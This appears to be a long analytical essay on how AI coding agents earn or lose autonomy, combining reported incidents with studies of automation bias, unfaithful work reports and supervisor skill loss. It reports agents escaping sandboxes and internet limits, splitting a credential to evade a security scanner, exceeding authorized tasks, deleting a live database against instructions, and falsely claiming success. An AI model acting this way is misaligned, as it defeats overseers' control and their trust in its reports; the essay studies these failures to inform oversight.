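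Users who had experienced a failure were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again than those who only considered it plausible, perhaps because they had learned how to deal with it. But Mittal and colleagues recruited people who use agents often, so anyone who had stopped using agents because of a failure would be missing from the results.

Companies can withdraw autonomy from a model for everyone at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one incident, the model was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed a public benchmark's instructions instead and posted them to GitHub, a code-sharing website. To do this, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside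 access.

In another incident, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them later. It was open with the user about doing this to get past the scanner, but this did not prevent the breach. Incidents like this one led OpenAI to pause access.

OpenAI then built new tests from these incidents and trained the model to remember instructions during long runs. It also let users see more of what the model was doing and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and the company judged the actions they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and has since been adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

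This resembles premise 2, because OpenAI gave the model more freedom after making it safer to use. But the evidence that persuaded OpenAI came largely from testing and monitoring, and the company does not mention any improvement in the model's reports about itself.

Some restrictions have nothing to do with how an agent behaves. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Such restrictions can be temporary. On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused under new requirements, though it continued to hold back some smaller runs.

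A later incident shows that withdrawing an agent's autonomy can be slow even when monitoring works. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had taken further precautions.

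At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the agent in that incident. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited both problems as reasons for the decision. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations.

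One improvement was that the model gave up less readily when a task became difficult. Mint describes a trade-off between this persistence and the risk of unsafe or unauthorized actions. An agent that gives up early is less useful but has fewer opportunities to exceed its instructions.

The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is strong evidence that an agent can lose autonomy through poor reporting, although the model might have failed on its unauthorized actions alone. The earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, is less clear evidence that better conduct earns autonomy, because accounts of its conduct conflict. OpenAI says it stayed within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

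## When silence is taken to mean success

A programmer who auto-approves her agent's actions no longer reads each command, so she depends on the agent's final report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow an agent's individual actions and that its report often becomes the main account of the work. Agents that pick up the work later may rely on the same report. The programmer knows where to look if the report lists a failure, but if it lists none, she has to decide whether the work succeeded or the agent left something out.

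### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

People who design alarms have long studied the same decision. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) follows earlier work by Joachim Meyer in separating two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance with alerts means acting when the system raises an alert, such as leaving the house when the smoke alarm rings. Reliance on silence means taking no precautions as long as the system raises no alert, such as going to bed without checking the stove because the alarm hasn't rung.

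An agent's failure report works like an alert. A programmer complies with it when she reopens a fix that the agent says it couldn't finish. She relies on silence when she releases a fix unread because the agent mentioned no problem. Silence here means only that the agent reports no failure, since it usually still announces that the work is done.

Whether an alert is worth acting on depends on how many alerts are false. Whether silence is safe depends on how often the agent fails and how many of its failures it leaves out. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a run failed when the agent reported no failure:

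P(failure | silence) = (f × m) / (f × m + (1 − f) × s)

f is the share of runs that fail, m is the miss rate, and s is the share of successful runs with no false alarm. The numerator covers silent failures, and the denominator covers all silent runs.

If an agent fails on 10% of its runs, reports half of those failures and raises no false alarms, every 1,000 runs will include 900 successes, 50 reported failures and 50 unreported ones. Of the 950 runs without a failure report, 5.3% will have failed. If the agent reported 95% of its failures, only 5 of the 905 runs without a report would have failed, or 0.6%.

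Even when an agent has a low miss rate, its silence can be unsafe if failures are common. Suppose the work is harder and half of 1,000 runs fail. The agent that reports 95% of its failures then leaves 25 failures among 525 silent runs, or 4.8%. A silent run from this agent is almost as likely to be a failure as one from the agent that reports only half of its failures on easier work.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine leading models on long programming projects in which each step built on the agent's own earlier code. In a sample of 2,157 steps, agents called the work complete and named no shortcoming in 52% of the failed steps and 73% of the successful ones. Since 65% of all steps failed, the formula gives a 57% chance of failure after such a report, which matches the paper's own count. That is only eight percentage points below the failure rate for all steps.

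The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 named gaps in 68% of its failed steps. Its steps failed 43% of the time overall and 26% of the time when it reported no gaps. For Grok 4.7, those rates were 86% and 82%. The steps were unusually hard, and a single failed check failed the whole step. Some steps failed only because correct code was slower than a reference solution, which the agent may have had no way of knowing. These failure rates therefore don't apply to everyday bug fixes, but they suggest that silence is stronger evidence of success from some agents than from others.

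Admissions of failure seem more dependable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, compared their final reports with the record of what they had done. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the final version of a file without having run that version.

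### How people respond to a silent aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment on what people do when an automated aid stays silent. Eighty students flew simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

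The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 3.92 errors | No instruction to follow |
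| All 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

The aided students missed about 41% of the unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 3% of the same events. The aid still improved performance overall, because it prevented many more ordinary errors than it caused, but this total counts every error equally. The aid prevented about 11 ordinary errors, added about four errors from wrong instructions and added 2.26 missed events. By my calculation, it would have done net harm if each missed event did more than about 3.2 times as much harm as any other error.

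 The students did not overrate the aid, either. It announced 94% of events, but on average they thought it announced about 81%.

People who said the aid let them hand off responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to miss more of the unannounced events. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people stop looking when they think looking is the machine's job.

Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told to verify everything the aid told them, some learned about the typical errors people make with such aids, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. None of these measures, nor working in pairs, measurably reduced the number of unannounced events they missed. Learning about the typical errors did help students resist wrong instructions. It seems easier to teach people to question what an aid tells them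 than to notice what it leaves out.

People can keep checking a silent aid if they know it often misses failures. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, one group of students had an aid that missed 32 of 40 failures, and they knew it was prone to misses. They caught about 95% of the failures it missed, but this worsened their performance on a steering task they had to do at the same time. A programmer would probably also keep checking an agent that was notorious for false claims of success. An agent is more dangerous when its silence usually does mean success.

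Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, tested an aid of that kind. Their 41 participants steered a simulated drone and looked for people in photographs, while an aid labeled each set of photographs "safe" or "danger". The aid missed 11 of 32 threats, but "safe" was still correct 84% of the time because most photographs contained no threat. Although participants received feedback after every trial, the rate at which they accepted "safe" without checking rose from 44% to 65% over 100 trials, and the number who almost always did so rose from 8 to 20. Their threat detection stayed about level while their steering improved, so for many of them checking less was a sensible use of attention. It would have been less sensible if a missed threat had lost them more than a few points.

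False alarms also affect how people respond to silence. Another group in Dixon and colleagues' experiment had an aid that raised many false alarms but never missed a failure. These students responded more slowly to true alerts. They also steered worse while the aid was silent, which suggests that they were watching the gauge when they didn't need to.

A later experiment separated the two kinds of accuracy more cleanly. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red cue for "target" and a green cue for "no target". For two groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time, but the red cue was right 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. The group with the less accurate red cue showed no measurable reliance on the green cue, while the other group clearly relied on it, although both should have relied on it equally. In the other two groups, the accuracy of the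 green cue did not significantly affect how students responded to the red one. With only 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

If programmers respond to agents in the same way, an agent's accurate admissions will make them more likely to take its silence as a sign of success. The admissions in *AgentSWE* were all consistent with the record, so a user who checked them would have had good reason to act on them. But she could not have learned from them how many failures the agents had left out. The students also found out after every image whether the cue had been right, while a programmer may never find out about a failure the agent didn't report.

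### When better reporting leaves more failures unnoticed

The agent in the earlier example fails on 100 of every 1,000 runs and reports half of those failures. A reviewer reads the 950 runs with no reported failure and catches 80% of the 50 failures among them, so 10 go unnoticed, or 1% of all runs. The agent's developer then improves its reporting to 95%. Only one failure would now go unnoticed if the reviewer kept reading those runs, but five would if she stopped.

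| Failures the agent reports | Does the reviewer read silent runs? | Unnoticed failures per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 10 |
| 95% | Yes | 1 |
| 95% | No | 5 |
| 50%, on unfamiliar tasks | No | 50 |

On the familiar tasks, it looks reasonable for the reviewer to stop reading silent runs. Unnoticed failures fall by half, and she saves all her reading time. At first she found one failure for every 24 silent runs she read, but after the improvement she would have to read about 226 to find one. She may therefore have good reasons to stop, even if working with a dependable agent has not reduced her effort or skill.

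If the agent's reporting rate falls back to 50% on unfamiliar tasks, 50 failures in every 1,000 runs go unnoticed. That is five times as many as when the agent was worse at reporting but the reviewer still read its work.

To break even without the reviewer, the agent has to leave out no more failures than used to get past both of them. If r₀ is the old reporting rate and c is the share of silent failures the reviewer caught, the new rate must be at least:

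r = 1 − (1 − r₀) × (1 − c)

With r₀ at 50% and c at 80%, the break-even point is 90%. The agent's failure rate cancels out as long as it doesn't change, so the break-even point is the same whether the agent fails often or rarely. It is higher for a better reviewer. If she had caught 95% of the silent failures, the agent would have to report 97.5% of its failures before she could stop reviewing without missing more failures than before.

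An average reporting rate above 90% can hide poor reporting on unfamiliar tasks. If an agent reports 95% of the time on familiar tasks and 50% on unfamiliar ones, its average falls below 90% once more than one run in nine is unfamiliar. That share will grow if a programmer gives the agent new kinds of work because it has done well on the old ones.

The reviewer would also have trouble noticing the change. If reporting falls from 95% to 50%, failure reports drop from 95 to 50 per 1,000 runs, as they would if the agent had become more competent. If the agent also fails twice as often on unfamiliar tasks, it sends 100 failure reports, about as many as before, while silent failures rise from 5 to 100. She could tell these cases apart only by checking the silent runs.

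How much reporting varies between tasks has to be measured, and it may not vary in the direction assumed here. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that false claims of success were more common on easier tasks, because agents announced completion after very little exploration. A reviewer who focused on the hard tasks would then be checking where false claims are less common.

### How one fault can cause an error and hide it

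Once the reviewer stops checking, the agent's report is a single point of failure, because nothing else will catch an error it misses. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe an agent from the coding service Lovable that wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing caught the mistake before more than 170 apps were published with it, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

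In 152 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. The collection covers many kinds of AI system, including chatbots, and contains only failures that somebody eventually discovered and made public. It therefore can't show how common silent failures are.

Engineers prefer a backup that fails for different reasons than the part it protects. An agent's report is a poor backup by this standard, because it relies on the same model, the same reading of the instruction and much of the same evidence as the work. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues examined, a user complained that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its code discarded every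 command it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. Its mistaken belief about the code had caused both the failed fix and the false report.

A misunderstood instruction has the same effect. Zeng and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for laying out web pages. The program passed every test the agent could see, but it got the size of floats, the boxes that text wraps around, wrong. Only two of the visible tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. An agent can write more tests, but Zeng and colleagues point out that it bases them on its own reading of the specification, so they pass even when that reading is wrong. An agent in this position would sincerely report success, as the model did in most of the missed confessions in OpenAI's experiment.

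Asking the agent to check again may not help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to verify a feature item by item. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature worked. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database lacked the necessary column. Asking the agent to look for bugs might have worked better, as it did for Kaddour and colleagues.

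Running the agent several times has a similar weakness. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, compared four models over 1,750 runs on 50 software problems. Silent failures made up 68% of failing runs for GPT-5 and 80% for Llama 4, both from 2025. The models tended to be wrong in the same way each time, so a supervisor comparing runs would have seen little disagreement. Repetition may expose more errors on long tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found mistakes less repeatable.

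A second AI system that reads only the report can also repeat the error. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that AI judges take an agent's confident language as evidence that it completed the task. In one set of personal-app tasks, 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly announced completion were false claims of success.

Sometimes an agent has evidence of a defect and dismisses it. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return an invalid number where the documentation called for zero. The agent accepted the result because the code from the previous release did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. In another, a checking tool flagged 11 parts of Claude Fable 5.1's code, and the agent judged them acceptable. It is hard to say whether these were honest misjudgments. An agent that reliably reports its honest mistakes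 will still not report a failure it is deliberately concealing.

Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. An unsupported claim may still be true, and a report can contain a minor false claim about work that succeeded, so the 37% is not a miss rate. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were faulty, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved.

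### What a second check adds

A natural reply is that imperfect failure reports are still useful. In the example above, a reviewer without reports would miss 20 failures per 1,000 runs, reports at the 95% rate without a reviewer would miss five, and the two together would miss one. On this view, dismissing the reviewer is the mistake, and better reporting clearly helps anyone who keeps her.

This is right as long as the reviewer catches failures that the agent leaves out. Suppose she would catch 80 of 100 failures on her own and the agent reports 50. If her chance of catching a failure doesn't depend on whether the agent reports it, she catches 40 of the 50 unreported ones and 10 remain. But the agent may report only obvious failures, all of which she would have caught anyway. She then catches 30 of the other 50. The reports save her time, but 20 failures still go unnoticed, the same number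 as without them.

She also has to keep checking after the reports improve, and the experiments on automation give some reason to doubt that she will. In Skitka's first study, anyone who just followed the aid would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. The aided students managed 88.67, so their own observation added less than one correct response, even though they had accurate gauges. In the experiment with blurred images, people who combined the cues with their own judgment would have done better by following the cues alone. A person and an aid together can do better than either alone, but the gain may be far smaller than the multiplication suggests.

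Checks that use evidence from outside the agent's own work are the most likely to catch what it misses. Zeng and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same steps and found that they differed mainly in what the agent checked its work against. In one project, two runs made the same unrequested upgrade, which changed how the program handled two web requests. Only one agent compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed the upgrade. These are examples rather than a controlled test, but a reviewer could apply the same principle by trying the feature herself or running tests the agent never saw.

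Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's actions. On 419 real reports, it scored 93% on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when just asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector should catch an agent that says it ran a test it never ran, but it may miss one that misread the instruction, wrote tests to match its misreading, and truthfully reported that they passed.

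Finally, the check has to come while someone can still prevent the harm. Wang and colleagues describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database in July 2025, despite an instruction to change nothing, and then reported that it had acted without permission. The report was accurate, but the founder learned of the deletion only afterward.

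## What dependable automation does to the person supervising it

An agent can gain autonomy even when its permissions stay the same. A programmer may still approve every command and read every summary, yet catch fewer mistakes for any of three reasons. She may put less time and attention into checking (effort), lose track of what the agent has done and what state the code is in (awareness), or lose the ability to find and fix a fault without help (skill). A bonus might restore her effort the same afternoon, but she still wouldn't know what the agent did overnight or regain her fluency in a programming language she has stopped using.

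### Approval fatigue

People with approval fatigue put less effort into reviewing requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% of those 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and that this defeated the point of using a fast tool.

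People relax more about some requests than others. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This suggests that people can return to careful checking within seconds when something looks risky. But people reported their own behavior, and someone who is skimming may not notice that a request is risky.

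Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. A careful user would approve just as many if 93% of the requests were harmless, so the rate alone is not evidence of fatigue. How people respond to requests they should refuse is more informative. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Those who approved actions one at a time allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were asked about, or 40%. This may not be fatigue either, because some of them may have misunderstood the requests from the start.

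Both problems appear in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 user reports about agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions went through on automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain any code, so reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped.

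If users put little effort into approving an agent's actions, its developer may eventually change the permissions too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. In August 2026, the company switched the default on several plans to auto mode, in which a classifier screens the agent's actions. Anthropic says that research by its own staff and third parties suggests auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles prompts. If that is right, the agent already had much of this autonomy in practice before the default changed.

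### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Approval prompts are tedious however good the agent is, so they don't show whether people check a better AI less. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's mathematics score.

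He randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one, and told them how good it was. The first 12 résumés were for practice, so the results cover the other 32, as judged by the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figures below for the two imperfect AIs combine his estimated effects with the averages for recruiters who had no AI.

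| | No AI | Worse AI (75%) | Better AI (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per résumé | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about 11 seconds less on each résumé than those with the worse one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also measured effort by clicks, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The job took about an hour, so effort can change quickly. However, recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI. The worse AI seems to have made people work harder, and there is little sign that the better one made them work less than they would have without AI.

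The evidence that they judged less accurately is weaker. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The paper's main claim depends on a measure that also counts how confident the recruiters were in each decision. On that measure, the gap was 0.21 points on a ten-point scale, which is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

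Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether the recruiters should have been involved at all. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but the recruiters who used it were right only about 74% of the time. The rates in the table imply that they overruled about 18 correct recommendations and 8 wrong ones out of every 100 it made. Even recruiters with the perfect AI overruled it about 15% of the time.

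With the worse AI, the recruiters' changes fixed about as many errors as they introduced. The same calculation implies that, in every 100 recommendations, they overruled about 23 correct ones and 24 of the 25 wrong ones. Catching nearly every error would be surprising, because their colleagues were right only 72% of the time without help. The figure for how often the recruiters followed the worse AI may therefore be unreliable.

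Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear in a new experiment. The recruiters read in their instructions that the better AI had performed "very well" and the worse one "well", so the wording may have mattered more than the AI's quality. He is more optimistic about the difference in time, the result that matters most for supervision. A programmer may also have more to contribute than the recruiters, who had only the résumé, because she can run the code or ask a customer what went wrong.

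### Why an organization might choose a less reliable AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows how a better AI could leave an organization worse off. It adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of a manager and a subordinate to an organization with an AI and an employee.

The AI finds the organization's best project, worth B, with probability E. The employee finds her own favorite project with probability e, which she can raise by working harder. Her favorite is worth b to her and αB to the organization, where α is at most 1.

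Suppose the AI has the final decision. The organization then uses the employee's project only when the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. She increases her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it gains her:

(1 − E)b = marginal cost of effort

As the AI improves, E rises and the left-hand side shrinks, so she works less because her work is less likely to matter.

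If she has the final decision instead, she chooses her own project when she finds one and otherwise accepts the AI's. The AI's project is worth βb to her, where β is at most 1, so the left-hand side becomes (1 − Eβ)b. She works at least as hard as she would without the final decision, but her effort still falls as the AI improves.

When the AI decides, the organization receives on average:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

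The first term is what the AI contributes, and the second is what the employee contributes when the AI finds nothing. Suppose B is 100, α is 0.9 and, as in the paper's simplest case, e equals 1 − E.

| Chance that the AI finds the best project | Chance that the employee finds one | Average payoff to the organization |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 90.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 72.5 |
| 80% | 20% | 83.6 |
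| 95% | 5% | 95.2 |

In this example, the organization is better off with no AI than with one that succeeds 80% of the time. The AI has to succeed about 89% of the time before it is worth having. If the best available AI fell below that threshold, the organization might deliberately use a less reliable one to keep the employee working. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the employee dislikes so much that she works harder to avoid them.

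This is a theoretical possibility, and the paper does not test it on real organizations. It also requires the employee's effort to respond strongly to the AI's quality. If her effort barely changes, or if her aims differ greatly from the organization's, a better AI is always preferable.

The result also depends on the model's assumption that the employee chooses her effort before she learns whether the AI has succeeded. If the AI honestly reported its success or failure first, she could do nothing when it had succeeded and work as hard as possible when it had failed, because her work would then be certain to count. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the organization would receive 50 + 0.5 × 90, or 95, instead of 72.5. Any improvement in the AI would help the organization, so it would have no reason to prefer a less reliable one.

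Imperfect reports keep most of this gain. If the AI reports 45 of its 50 failures in every 100 cases, the employee solves those 45. In the other 55 cases, the chance that the AI has failed is only 9%, so she puts in little effort and finds a project about 9% of the time. Between four and five cases remain unsolved, compared with 25 without reports. However, without reports she would have caught half of the five unreported failures, and now she catches almost none. These misses could do more harm outside the model, where an agent's undetected failure could mean a deleted database rather than just a missed project.

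Real people may not redirect their effort this neatly, but there is some evidence that redirecting it works. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who received only the statements the AI was unsure about spent less than half as much time overall, with no loss of accuracy.

### Losing track of the work

A supervisor can lose awareness even when trying hard. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on research about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She concluded from earlier vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person can watch a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

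Rebuilding awareness also takes time. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have those minutes, so she acts on very little information. A programmer reading a summary of an agent's overnight work can usually stop the agent and study the code before she changes anything. But if the agent is deleting records as she reads, she too has to act before she knows much about what is happening.

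Automation doesn't always reduce awareness. Bainbridge describes a study in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency. The researchers suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots to think about other things. An agent that handles routine edits could likewise free up time that a programmer might use to think about the design of the whole program.

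The irony in Bainbridge's title is that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. That includes taking over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than running the plant normally, yet operators get less practice the better the automation works.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them and that people retrieve knowledge less easily when they rarely need it. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have had those skills.

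Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reviews other people's research and contains no new data. Much of that research is about people who used AI to write, diagnose or decide, not people who supervised an agent. It therefore supports the claim that people lose skill when they stop doing a task themselves, but not the stronger claim that checking an agent's work causes the loss. A programmer who examines an agent's code closely may keep more of her skill than one who only approves it.

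Direct measurements of lost skill are rare even in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began using an AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. They compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

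Detection fell by about a fifth within months, but the AI may not have caused all of the drop. The study had no randomized comparison group, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The doctors may also have kept their skills but paid less attention without the AI's prompts, in which case they could regain their earlier performance quickly. The study did not test whether detection recovered after the doctors had worked without the AI for a while.

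A small study of beginners reports the opposite. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with such an AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. With only six doctors, the difference could easily come from the doctors themselves rather than their training. Still, a system that shows learners what they have missed could plausibly teach them to find it.

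One objection is that AI affects people's thinking only modestly and that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorize actions as part of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Both replies are plausible, but neither shows how much skill a supervisor loses or how long she would need to regain it.

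They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the training will favor confident, simplified summaries. Those summaries would make careful review harder. This too is a hypothesis, and it holds only if the company treats approval as evidence of good work without checking it against anything else.

### How failure reports change a supervisor's practice

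Bainbridge's paper gives a reason to want agents to report their failures. She points out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and says that automatic systems "should fail obviously". An agent that says it couldn't fix the login bug fails more obviously than one that covers the bug with a temporary patch. She also notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at controlling the process and thinking about it.

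A failure report gives a programmer practice in diagnosing and repairing a fault, but not in noticing one. In the earlier example, the agent fails on 100 of every 1,000 runs, and the reviewer catches 80% of the failures the agent doesn't report.

| | Failures reported to her | Failures she finds unaided |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports 50% of its failures | 50 | 40 |
| The agent reports 95% of its failures | 95 | 4 |
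| The agent fails a tenth as often and reports 50% | 5 | 4 |

Better reporting nearly doubles the number of reported faults the supervisor can learn from, but leaves her with a tenth as much practice in finding faults herself. If the agent becomes more competent instead, she loses just as much of that practice and most of her practice with reported faults. Honest reporting therefore threatens her skills less than competence does, although only competence reduces the number of failures. This assumes she studies the reported faults. If she tells the agent to try again each time, she gets little practice of either kind.

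There seem to be no studies that measure how well supervisors find faults before and after an agent's reporting improves, but an example can show how much a loss of skill would matter. Suppose the reviewer still reads the runs with no reported failure, but her chance of catching a failure falls from 80% to 64%, a drop of one fifth, like the drop in adenoma detection in Poland. With the agent that reports 95% of its failures, unnoticed failures rise from 1 to about 2 per 1,000 runs. That is still far below the 10 that went unnoticed when the agent reported only half. But if the agent's reporting falls back to 50% on unfamiliar work, 18 failures per 1,000 runs go unnoticed, compared with 10 if she had kept her skill.

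## Whether reports stay honest once they earn delegation

In the calculations so far, an agent's honesty is fixed. But if honest reports win an agent more work, and the agent or its developer gains from that work, the agent may report honestly only as long as honesty brings more gain than lying.

### Advisers who invest in a reputation

Economists have studied this problem in human advisers. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a little uncertainty about players' payoffs to a standard model in which reputation had played no part. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modeled someone deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point he may benefit from taking advantage of that credibility. As Morris (1997) summarizes the result,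 a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

A two-round example shows how the choice can depend on the stakes. A client can follow an adviser's tip or ignore it. She gains the amount at stake if she follows a true tip and loses it if she follows a false one. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains what she loses and vice versa. She thinks there is a 60% chance that he is a friend, and she finds out after each round whether the tip was true.

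The enemy always lies in round two, because he has no later round to protect. His choice in round one depends on the order of the stakes:

| Stakes | Enemy's choice in round one | Round one | Round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000, then $10,000 | Tells the truth | −$1,000 | +$10,000 | +$9,000 |
| $1,000, then $10,000 | Lies | +$1,000 | $0 | +$1,000 |
| $10,000, then $1,000 | Tells the truth | −$10,000 | +$1,000 | −$9,000 |
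| $10,000, then $1,000 | Lies | +$10,000 | $0 | +$10,000 |

When the small stakes come first, the client learns nothing from a true tip, because a friend and an enemy would both have given it. She still thinks there is a 60% chance that he is a friend, so she is right to follow the second tip, which is worth $2,000 to her on average despite a 40% chance of losing $10,000. When the large stakes come first, a true tip proves that he is a friend, because with these payoffs an enemy tells the truth in round one only if the stakes in round two are more than twice as large.

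A more suspicious client learns more from the small first round. If her confidence starts at 40%, an enemy who always told the truth in that round would gain nothing, because she would still ignore his second tip. He therefore lies a third of the time in the first round, so a true tip raises her confidence to 50%, just enough for her to consider following the next one.

### The Confidence Game

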